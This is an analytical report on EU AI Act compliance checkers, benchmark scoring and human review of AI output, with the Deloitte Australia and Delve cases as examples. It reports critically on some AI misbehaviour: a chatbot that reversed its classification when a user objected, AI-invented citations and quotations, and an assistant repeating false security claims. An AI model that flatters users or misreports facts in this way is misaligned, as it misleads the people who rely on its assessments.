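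Even these counts overstate what the tools check, because a tool can cover an article without examining anything. The one questionnaire that covers Article 10 can only record what users claim about their data. The customised ChatGPT is the only tool in the sample that covers both classification and the high-risk requirements and also accepts documents, but its coverage may depend on how the user words the prompts.

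Tao and colleagues think the gap arises because a few questions can settle a classification, while Articles 9 to 15 require information about datasets, logs, security controls and how a company works. This is probably right, so adding more questions to a questionnaire would not help much, because a founder can easily answer "yes" to "Is your training data representative?" whether or not it is.

### What the reports contain

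Four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that did not state the user's role, and three of those four never asked for it. Without the role, a report can assign a provider's duties to the CV company's customers, or a deployer's duties to the company itself. Only two of the eight identified what kind of thing they were assessing, such as an AI system or a general-purpose model.

The reports ranged from an average of 46 words for the briefest checker to 1,023 for a fixed questionnaire from a company called ARQNXS. The ARQNXS reports included a compliance score, which can only reflect the user's own answers. They did not state the user's role, and the researchers found no disclaimer. Of all the reports, these would probably look the most convincing in a procurement file.

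The researchers measured hedging by counting the sentences that contained at least one of 213 words and phrases from a list linguists had compiled to find uncertain statements. The overall average was 65%, and individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%. The Commission's checker reached 83%. The rates in two collections of mostly scientific text are 13% to 23%, though scientific papers have a different purpose and some legal uncertainty is real.

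The amount of hedging in a report isn't a reliable guide to how difficult the legal question is. The spam filter and the research model were among the easiest cases and had the highest rates of hedging, while CV screening had the lowest. Tao and colleagues also found that reports often failed to distinguish doubt about the facts from conditions in the law. "Your system may be high-risk" could mean that the user left something out, or that the answer depends on a further condition in the Act.

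The reports were also better at naming duties than at telling users how to meet them. The researchers found 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", and 168 of them contained no practical instruction. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty, which is useful for a company that has a lawyer to work out how to comply.

### Answers that nobody checks

Input validation means checking data before a program acts on it, as when an online form rejects a date of birth in the future. The 12 checkers had no visible input validation, though some would be easy to add. If the founder selects "recruitment" and later says that the product does not evaluate people, simple code could flag the conflict. But no form can establish whether the training data came from where she says it did, so somebody has to look at the data.

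A badly worded question can force an honest user to give a false answer. The TÜV Risk Navigator questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned. The legal ban concerns law enforcement, so it would not cover a shop that wanted to recognise known thieves by their faces, though the shop's system would probably be high-risk and would also have to comply with data protection law. To reach the questions that applied to it, the shop would have to deny using biometric identification, and its report would then rest on that false answer.

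Another checker avoided the problem by including the limits of the ban in its question, with the wording "real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement". The Risk Navigator, which has this mistake, also had the lowest hedge rate of the eight tools, at 34%, so its reports were the most definite in the study.

Tao and colleagues answered the questions themselves, using facts they had written. Real users make mistakes that the researchers would not. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied real users at an international company with more than 100,000 employees. They built a branching questionnaire for the Act and had two legal experts confirm its logic. They then watched 11 employees apply it to their current AI projects and had 67 others use it alone.

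Users still made mistakes. When asked about banned practices, several of the 11 considered how somebody might misuse their system rather than its intended purpose, which often led to a wrong classification. Others struggled with "safety component", which the Act and EU machinery law define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it without noticing the error. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the question on other EU product laws. Only six clicked the button for an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support.

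Schnitzer and colleagues did not report how many classifications were correct, so their study gives no error rate. It does show that sound legal logic is not enough for a correct classification when users misunderstand the questions. Users who think about possible misuse probably classify too strictly, but misreading a definition can make the result too strict or too lenient.

Companies also have reasons to answer selectively. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments send to companies selling them AI. They also interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that buyers need. Officials wanted the forms for due diligence, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk chore. The coalition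 of governments behind the form mainly checks whether vendors have answered every question, not whether the answers are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation between vendor and buyer. The vendors had good reason to be guarded, since they were writing for buyers and often for the public. A founder using a checker alone has less reason to be guarded, but she has no buyer to ask her follow-up questions.

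### Two unstable chatbot answers

Conversational assistants avoid some of the problems of rigid forms because they can answer follow-up questions, but their answers can be unstable. The customised ChatGPT that classified the same system differently on GPT-4o and GPT-5 consists of its builder's instructions on top of a general OpenAI model, so its answers can change even if the builder changes nothing. A company that had saved the GPT-4o answer might be unable to reproduce it once OpenAI withdrew that model.

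A chatbot's answers can vary between runs of the same model, so this one pair doesn't prove that the model caused the difference or show how often it would happen.

The assistant that changed its classification after a user objected shows a problem that questionnaires don't have. A questionnaire gives a new result only if the user changes an answer, and the company can record and explain that change later. A chat assistant can change its result just because the user disagrees. The best assistants in this year's AI Act challenge mostly kept their answers when a simulated user questioned them, so newer tools may be less likely to do this.

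### Why a benchmark score is not a finding of compliance

COMPL-AI, one of the two evidence analysers in the sample, tests language models directly instead of relying on the user's description. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's legal duties into 18 technical requirements and matched 12 of them with existing or new benchmarks. For example, Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The researchers turned this into a requirement that a model should not pass itself off as human, and tested for this with 74 scenarios containing yes/no questions. The score is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1. COMPL-AI then takes simple averages of the scores to produce one for each of the Act's principles and one overall.

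The benchmarks test a model in isolation, whereas the high-risk duties apply to a whole system. If the CV company built its product on one of these models, the fairness scores would be the most relevant. One of the two fairness benchmarks tests whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex, and the other tests whether its recommendations change with users' personal characteristics. Neither involves ranking CVs or covers the company's own instructions, filters or data.

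Some tests also can't detect the problem they are meant to find. All 12 models that Guldimann and colleagues tested scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data, because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers had to guess which people's details a model might have memorised. They say such benchmarks are largely ineffective. A buyer who sees only the score could easily conclude that the model protects personal data.

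Averaging also hides failures. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, because its marks for privacy and harmless content were nearly perfect. Under the Act, a provider whose system breaches Article 15 can't make up for it by performing well in other areas.

There is also no official pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues write that they can't turn scores into conclusions about compliance until the standards exist, and that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software". They did conclude that no popular model complied with the Act, but mainly because developers' documentation disclosed too little about training and data. INSAIT (2024), the Bulgarian institute that helped build COMPL-AI, quoted a Commission spokesperson in its release announcement who welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step". The developers are now replacing many of the tests,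 and they warn on the project's page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, *COMPL-AI*) that old and new scores are not directly comparable.

Companies already use these scores when deciding whether to approve a model. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built on COMPL-AI at the French bank BNP Paribas so that managers and compliance staff could read the results without an engineer. It also describes an earlier review in which somebody asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. The answer was in a 209-line log, and the score was based on ten responses. Five correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 24% to 76%, a range the score alone does not show.

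The dashboard makes such details much easier to find, but it also has a summary gauge that weights cyberattack resilience at 35%, toxicity at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. With these weights, the scores that Guldimann and colleagues published for Mistral-7B would come to about 65 out of 100, even though the model scored only 0.27 on cyberattack resilience. Quériaux and colleagues call the gauge a navigational aid, list failed requirements first, and state that the scores are not legal conclusions about conformity. Six of the 18 requirements have no benchmark, and the dashboard sends five of those to people to review or attest.

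The gaps are larger for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must assess risks such as loss of human control. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice for these models. On average, about 93% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination or unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. The six were mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the result may not apply to specialised safety tests. But a developer could not meet its duties with the benchmarks that usually appear in launch announcements alone.

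### An earlier warning

Concern about such tools predates the Act. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. These included guidance documents, self-assessment scoring systems from Canada and Dubai, and testing software from Singapore. Kaye and Dixon warned that such tools could create "a false sense of confidence" unless somebody also evaluated the tools.

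According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38% of the 18 tools reviewed contained "faulty fixes", such as measurement methods researchers had shown to be unsuitable outside their original use. Kaye and Dixon call this "off-label" use, by analogy with medicines. For example, a European bank that used the four-fifths rule to certify a credit-scoring system would be using it off-label, because American regulators designed the rule as a rough screen for hiring. VentureBeat adds that some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also develop the kinds of AI systems the tools measure.

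The sample was small, and the finding concerns what the tools recommend, not whether following them harmed anyone. But it predates most AI Act checkers, and Tao and colleagues found the same weakness three years later.

### The defence that checkers only orient users

The makers of checkers can reply that they never promised more than a starting point. Six of the eight questionnaires carry a disclaimer, and many recommend professional review. The Risk Navigator offers to classify a product's risk, so it shouldn't be faulted for not auditing training data. Tao and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend the tools for first orientation and note that a classification tool has done its job once it identifies a high-risk system. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job matching, similarly notes that assessment catalogues, which are ready-made lists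 of questions and required evidence, help companies prepare but can't establish conformity by themselves.

This is a good answer to the complaint about Articles 9 to 15, but a weaker one to the complaints about the missing roles and the biometric question, because a tool that leaves out the user's role or reports a ban that does not apply also fails to orient the user. The tools' names weaken the answer further. Half of the 12 tools, including the Commission's, have "compliance" or "conformity" in their titles, and a customer who receives only the result may never see the disclaimer on the website.

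### A study of real systems

This evidence doesn't show how often checkers mislead real companies. Tao and colleagues did not establish definitive legal answers, because these often depend on detailed facts and exceptions, and they give no overall error rate for the 48 reports. They collected one report for each pairing of case and questionnaire, and two people coded the results by consensus without measuring how often they initially disagreed. Some of the tools have probably changed since the study.

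A study that could settle the matter would use real products. Each company's own staff would use a checker as they normally would. Specialists with access to the code, contracts, test results and engineers would then establish the facts and reach their own conclusion. Where the checker's result differed from the specialists' conclusion, the researchers would enter the specialists' facts into the same checker. If the result became correct, the staff's answers had caused the error. If it stayed wrong, the tool's rules were wrong or it lacked a necessary question. The researchers should also return some months later to see whether companies with a reassuring result had stopped seeking advice.

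If about 20% of results were wrong, the study would need roughly 250 products to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The Commission's old estimate for reviewing one product's documents went up to €7,500. At that price, the specialists alone would cost about €1.9 million, and inspecting code and interviewing engineers would cost more. A pilot with 50 products could give a first idea of whether most mistakes come from the users or the tools, though not a precise error rate.

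## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Vendors and professional bodies say a qualified person should check an assessment, whether its errors come from the tool's rules or the user's answers. Many compliance checkers recommend professional review. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers to verify what generative AI produces and to supervise its use. An accounting professor told CFO Dive that AI output needs the same review as work by "an intern or new hire".

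Human review works as a remedy only if the reviewer finds the errors. Good experiments now show that people produce better legal work with AI than without it, but most of them don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, even against other evidence. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency. A compliance checker is not normally high-risk, so its vendor has no such duty.

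The clearest experiments come from other fields. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A lawyer reviewing the CV company's assessment could make either mistake, by not noticing that it ignores the date of first sale or by accepting its claim that the product is exempt.

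Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Lawyers have more time than radiologists and can look up the rule, so these percentages may not carry over to legal review.

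In the earlier example, a tool passed 620 of 1,000 systems, and 80 of those passes were wrong. A reviewer who caught 20% of the wrong passes and never overturned a right one would lower the share of passes that were wrong from 12.9% to 10.6%. A reviewer who caught 45% would lower it to 7.5%. Either reviewer would make the passes more reliable, but by much less than a customer might expect from an assessment described as "reviewed by a lawyer".

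Rare errors are also harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search computer displays for a target, as a baggage screener does. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the GDPR test described earlier, about 1.5% of the best system's claims lacked support, so a reviewer would read roughly 66 supported claims for every unsupported one. Review may therefore get worse as tools improve, as Li and colleagues predicted with their "accuracy paradox".

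### Why legal analysis is hard to check

Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer who doesn't already know about Article 111(2) can notice that an assessment omits it only by working through the Act independently, which repeats the work the tool was supposed to do.

Checking that real citations support their claims is slow. The best system in the GDPR test made about 18 claims per answer. At five minutes a claim, checking one answer takes an hour and a half. If a lawyer could have written the answer in two hours, the tool has saved at most 30 minutes, and a reviewer with a deadline will be tempted to skim.

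Even a reviewer who knows where an error is may correct only part of it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing contained nonexistent quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer, who had to pay $2,500 himself, chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff.

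### Experiments on AI-assisted legal work

The best-known trial of tools like today's is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025). According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students at two American universities each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, and two with Vincent, a legal tool that uses retrieval. The researchers randomly assigned the tools to tasks.

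Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and time, in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. In an earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

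Work that students did with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced some that students could have removed but did not. We can't calculate a catch rate from this, because the trial counted only the hallucinations left in the submissions, not those the students deleted.

A trial published in April 2026 addressed a different worry, that people who rely on AI will lose the knowledge they need to check it. Midwest Frontier AI, a commentator's site, reports that Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz ran it with about 100 second- and third-year law students. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, students who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no worse later, and AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. This is encouraging, but a single exercise is little evidence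 about a compliance officer who has approved AI drafts every day for two years.

The closest study to compliance review is probably *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and in debt cases a reviewer has to check that the collector's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that highlights and cites the relevant passages, then tested it in a randomised trial. Reviewers who used it were faster and more accurate. The researchers think theirs may be the first study to find significant and meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy when people work with AI on a legal task.

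How the tool presents its output seems to matter. The same paper summarises a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the source text, which they may skip if they have a summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes another approach, which is to expect errors in summaries and point reviewers to likely omissions and unsupported claims.

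Only one of these studies concerned compliance itself. Tan and colleagues (2025), also summarised in the default-judgment paper, had four software lawyers use a specialised model to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not quantify any change in accuracy.

### The Deloitte Australia review

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte had to check the system against the law and the department's own policy, so the review was a compliance assessment, though not one under an AI law. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a 237-page final report dated 4 July.

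Deloitte's letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, explains how its team used AI. The department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Just before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house platform running OpenAI models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Both tasks look clerical, which may be why they got too little scrutiny. Deloitte wrote that it had trained the whole team to check AI output against the sources, and that the review had corrected some errors but missed others.

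| When | Who looked | What they found | What they missed or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Deloitte's team | Some AI errors | Invented works and an invented quotation |
| 1 July 2025 | A department official | Broken links and page-number faults | The invented works |
| By 22 August | Chris Rudge, a legal academic | Up to 20 errors | |
| 22 August | Deloitte, after press questions | Faults in 11 footnotes | The invented quotation |
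| 27 August | The *Australian Financial Review* | The invented quotation | |
| September | A second Deloitte review | More wrong references | Citation errors that academics found in October |

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that, in the department's own check, an official listed 12 "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The invented books had no links, so clicking on links could not expose them. The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to send feedback.

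Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, exposed the errors seven weeks after the date on the final report. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he first noticed a book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. He knew at once that it didn't exist. An equally careful reader who didn't know her work would have needed to look the book up.

When the press asked about the errors, Deloitte assured the department that they were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper pointed out that the report quoted a judge on who must prove a welfare debt. The court's orders contained neither the quotation nor the paragraphs cited as its source. Rudge considered this the more serious error, because the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance.

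The corrections also had problems. The final report cited one invented book in six footnotes, each time with different page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter and gave no page numbers. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that the reissued version contained new citation errors, and that two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the claims it was now cited for. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original.

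The department also checked the references one by one. It flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries on its check sheet for the final report, about half of those because the checker could not find the source. But the notes mainly cover whether a work exists and whether its title, date and link are right, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The department marked one article as accurate in both documents, although they placed it in two different journals, so someone whose only job was to check citations probably missed at least one error.

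Thorough checking would not have been expensive. Confirming that 140 sources exist would take about 12 hours, assuming five minutes per source, and reading the cited pages would take about 47 hours, assuming 20 minutes per source. Deloitte had to repay A$97,587, or 22% of its fee. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained in its letter requesting the repayment that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors.

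Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with its September letter, which described a review that took place but missed some errors. The case shows trained people failing to catch errors if the September account is right, but if the October account is right, it is evidence that firms skip review under pressure and weaker evidence of how well review works. The public documents don't establish which account is right, and both could be partly true.

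*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a December newspaper article, reported that the partner responsible was leaving and that the Department of Finance had asked other agencies whether they had concerns about Deloitte's work. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) had already described similar suspicions about a health report for a Canadian province.

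Deloitte has always maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and none of these documents shows a recommendation to be wrong. The case still reflects poorly on review. The errors were of the easiest kind to catch, and an outsider found them only because the department had published the report. The CV company's assessment would probably stay in a procurement file, where outsiders like Rudge would not read it.

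### Court cases with invented material

Court cases provide many more examples. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025).

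These cases show that people fail to catch invented citations before filing them, even when a court can punish them for it. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is weak evidence about trained lawyers.

The count can't yield an error rate either, because it is the product of three unknown numbers: how many filings used AI, what share of those contained invented material, and what share of those a court noticed and wrote about. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally covers only cases where a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and Charlotin, who maintains it, writes that the number of fake citations in filings is necessarily larger. Its coverage is also better for the United States than for most countries. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination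 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The trend is just as ambiguous. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He may well be right, but the count would have fallen by the same amount if the filings hadn't changed and judges had become 19% less likely to mention a fake citation. If judges stayed just as likely to mention one while AI use in filings grew by half, the error rate fell by 46%, much more than the count did.

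Courts are also unusually good at catching errors, because the opposing side gains from finding a fake case and the judge may look it up. A company that has just passed a compliance assessment has no opponent checking the result, and nobody keeps a comparable database of wrong assessments.

### When review works

Review seems to work best when the tool points to the passage behind each claim and the requirements are definite, as in the default-judgment trial. It also helps if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to be surprised, as Rudge was, and has something to gain from finding a fault. Review is weakest when the reviewer also wants the document finished, has a day to read it, and sees only a polished draft with no sign of what it leaves out. Much compliance work is probably closer to the weak case, because the reviewer is often the company's own employee and many questions under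 Articles 9 to 15 have no definite answer yet.

Reviewers could also write down their own conclusion before they see the tool's, so that the draft can't anchor them. This takes more work, since they have to do much of the analysis themselves, but it is the only one of these measures that deals directly with omissions.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked 380 law students, apparently in India, how often they check AI citations against law reports. Surveys can't measure how well reviewers catch errors, though, because people can't report the errors they failed to notice.

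A trial could show whether reviewers catch the errors in AI-generated compliance assessments. Researchers would give compliance officers and lawyers realistic files on AI products, about half of them containing a breach that a panel of specialists had agreed on. They would randomly assign each review to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI assessment to check, or an AI assessment that appears only after the reviewer has recorded a conclusion. The AI assessments would contain errors the tool made naturally, including omissions, and reviewers would have the time that firms normally allow. The main result would be the share of breaches that reviewers missed in each condition. Researchers would also report false alarms and hours worked.

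If reviewers working alone missed 20% of breaches and those checking an AI assessment missed 30%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 reviews of files with a breach in each condition. Including an equal number of compliant files brings the total to about 1,700 reviews, and somewhat more would be needed because reviews by the same person are not independent. At two hours each, 1,700 reviews would take about 3,500 hours.

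People who know they are in a trial will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate how well human review works. If reviewers still passed more breaches with the AI assessment than without it, a vendor could no longer cite their sign-off as a safeguard against the tool's errors. If they passed fewer, the case for cheap assessment with a human check would be much stronger.

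## What compliance vendors have promised and delivered

A buyer who can't count on a reviewer to catch errors may rely on the vendor's word instead. Vendors promise a great deal in their marketing but much less when asked to take responsibility for a result.

### Promises and small print

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that prepares companies for security and privacy audits. In December 2025 its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, answered doubts about its reports by telling customers "I personally assure you that you are in compliance". DeepDelver (2026) reproduced the email in *Delve*. After the doubts became public in March, Delve stated in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it "does not issue compliance reports" and that customers must review and finalise their own documents.

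Contracts for business software typically cap what the vendor owes at the fees the customer paid over the past year, exclude lost profits, and state that the product gives no legal advice. Suppose the CV company has a turnover of €2 million and pays €3,000 a year for a checker on those terms. A small firm that breaches a provider's high-risk duties can be fined up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so the company could be fined up to €60,000. If the breach followed from a false pass, the vendor would owe the company at most €3,000.

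Vendors can reasonably decline to guarantee a whole assessment, because they can't check most of what a user tells them and can't insure a €60,000 risk on a €3,000 product without raising the price. But this doesn't explain why they also refuse to take responsibility for their statement of the law, which they control. A vendor that really makes no legal errors could guarantee that part at almost no cost, and buyers would learn more from the guarantee than from the marketing.

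### Sorena's test of its own product

Sorena AI's platform covers the EU AI Act and privacy, security and sustainability rules. In January 2026 two auditors scored its research assistant and a general-purpose AI assistant on 43 compliance research sessions with a total of 4,332 requirements. Sorena AI (2026) reported that its assistant covered every requirement with no factual errors, while the general assistant averaged 25% coverage and made 183 errors. The company described the test as internal and said results may vary.

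Even taken at face value, zero errors across 4,332 requirements is weaker evidence than it appears. If each requirement were an independent test, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.07%. But errors cluster within sessions, so it is safer to count sessions. With no errors in 43 sessions, up to about 7% of sessions could still contain an error.

Several other things could produce a perfect score. Sorena did not explain in its announcement who wrote the list of requirements. If the list came from the same library of regulations that its assistant searches, full coverage is almost guaranteed, and any duty missing from the library would also be missing from the list. Sorena also did not explain who employed the auditors, whether they knew which product had written each answer, or who chose the sessions.

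The comparison is also hard to interpret because Sorena did not name the general assistant or describe its instructions. The sessions averaged about 100 requirements each, so an assistant that gave a two-page answer to a broad question would miss most of them however good it was. It would probably do much better if asked for a complete list. In the public AI Act challenge, no system got much more than 90% of the questions fully right. The scores aren't comparable because that challenge asked much narrower questions, but a perfect record is so far from the public results that a buyer should ask to see the transcripts. Sorena's test measured only research, not judgment about a company's own facts.

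### What DeepDelver alleged about Delve

The best-documented dispute about a compliance vendor involves Delve, though it concerns security and privacy reports, mostly SOC 2, and not the AI Act. Founded in 2023, Delve went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 on the promise that AI agents could make a company compliant in days.

In late December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. On 18 March 2026 a group of former customers, writing as DeepDelver, published a long analysis of the leaked files.

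DeepDelver found 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak. News reports often describe 493 of them as nearly identical, but 493 is the number that contained the same sentence about endpoint security software. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had written its own description of its systems, and its report was the only one without the endpoint sentence. According to DeepDelver, even that report had the same list of controls and the same auditor's conclusions as the others.

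The reports' conclusions are stronger evidence than their boilerplate. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, which for Delve's customers was usually three months. All 259 such reports in the leak recorded that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left. If each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about one in 590,000. In all 259 reports, a control on cyber insurance also went untested on the grounds that no incident had occurred. That reason is irrelevant, because an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

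DeepDelver also described drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and overall opinion before the customer had filled in its description, network diagram or signature. One draft came from a spreadsheet row where almost every field was the letter "g". DeepDelver compared the draft for a company called Ziina with the published report and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature.

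Other allegations concern the evidence. Delve's platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings, ten default risks and accounts of simulated security incidents, which customers could accept with a click. When the author's company failed to enrol some employees in time, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete anyway. Each customer could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any work.

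### What Delve denied and what it conceded

| Subject | Allegation | Delve's denial | What Delve conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit opinions | Delve wrote the conclusions before any audit | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls |
| Similar reports | Nearly every report came from one template | Overlap is normal, because companies share standard sets of controls | It uses templates, which it says the auditors provide |
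| Evidence | Delve supplied fabricated evidence | These were templates for customers to edit | The platform needed to make this clearer |
| Auditors | Delve steered customers to firms that signed anything | Customers can choose their own auditor, and Delve's network is independent and accredited | It is removing firms that don't meet its standards |
| The leak | Delve exposed confidential drafts | A malicious attacker took the data | In December, it blamed human error for making the document public |

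The concession about drafts matters most because both sides roughly agree on the order of events but disagree about what happened next. If auditors tested the controls and changed the draft where necessary, an early draft is sloppy but may be harmless. If they signed it unchanged, there was no audit in any useful sense. The Ziina comparison supports the second possibility for one company. A customer could find out what happened with its own report by asking the auditor for the working papers.

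Delve's response changed over about two weeks. It first rejected the allegations outright, then offered customers free repeat audits by accredited accountants, free penetration tests (in which specialists try to break into a system) and letters from auditors to show their own customers. In early April, Kaushik apologised for the inconvenience to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He also announced that Delve would halt any automation that touched audit workflows. He did not admit fraud, and he attributed the posts to an attacker who had bought Delve under false pretences and stolen its data.

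How someone obtained the files has little bearing on whether the reports are sound. Delve described the spreadsheet as its own stolen property, which also made it hard to argue that the files were fake.

MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* that Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar called this "parting ways". In a second post, DeepDelver accused Delve of taking software from one of its customers. Kaushik replied that the code was open source under a licence that allows commercial use.

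### How far to believe the allegations

DeepDelver is anonymous and clearly angry, and Delve's competitors would benefit from the story. These are reasons to be cautious about claims that rest on DeepDelver's word or on guesses about motive, such as which executives knew what. They matter much less for the text comparisons, because DeepDelver published the files and anyone can repeat the searches.

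The spreadsheet was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", after one of the audit firms, so the files can't show how other auditors treated Delve's customers. DeepDelver estimates that over 99% of customers in the previous six months used Accorp or a related firm, Gradient, but gives less evidence for this than for the shared text. DeepDelver also alleges that both firms operate from India behind American mailing addresses, which Delve denies.

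In May, Chio (2026) called the allegations unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. They still seem to be, as no court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding by early December 2026 on whether the reports were fraudulent. It is well established that the reports shared a template, and it is plausible to infer from this that no real testing took place.

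### Templates and dependent auditors

Very little of this involves a language model making a mistake. A script that pastes a company's name into a document can't hallucinate, and DeepDelver complains that the product contained almost no AI. One feature that did use AI, an assistant, answered about 70% of a customer's security questionnaire, a figure Kaushik has cited as evidence that the AI works. Some of those answers described a 200-hour penetration test and regular backup drills that had never happened. The assistant had accurately reproduced these claims from the company's policies, which were Delve's templates, so a benchmark of the kind that measures legal error would have scored it well.

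The auditors should have caught the false policies, but an auditor that gets most of its work from one platform has a strong reason not to fail that platform's customers. DeepDelver was told that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. If that was true, a pass could not distinguish a secure company from an insecure one. The low price also left little money for careful work. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, a director offered the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits for under $2,000.

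In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned auditors that unrealistic deadlines, or a referring platform that promises favourable outcomes, could put their independence in question. It quoted an accountant who explained that auditors can be liable for false claims a third party makes on their behalf if the auditors endorse those claims by act or omission.

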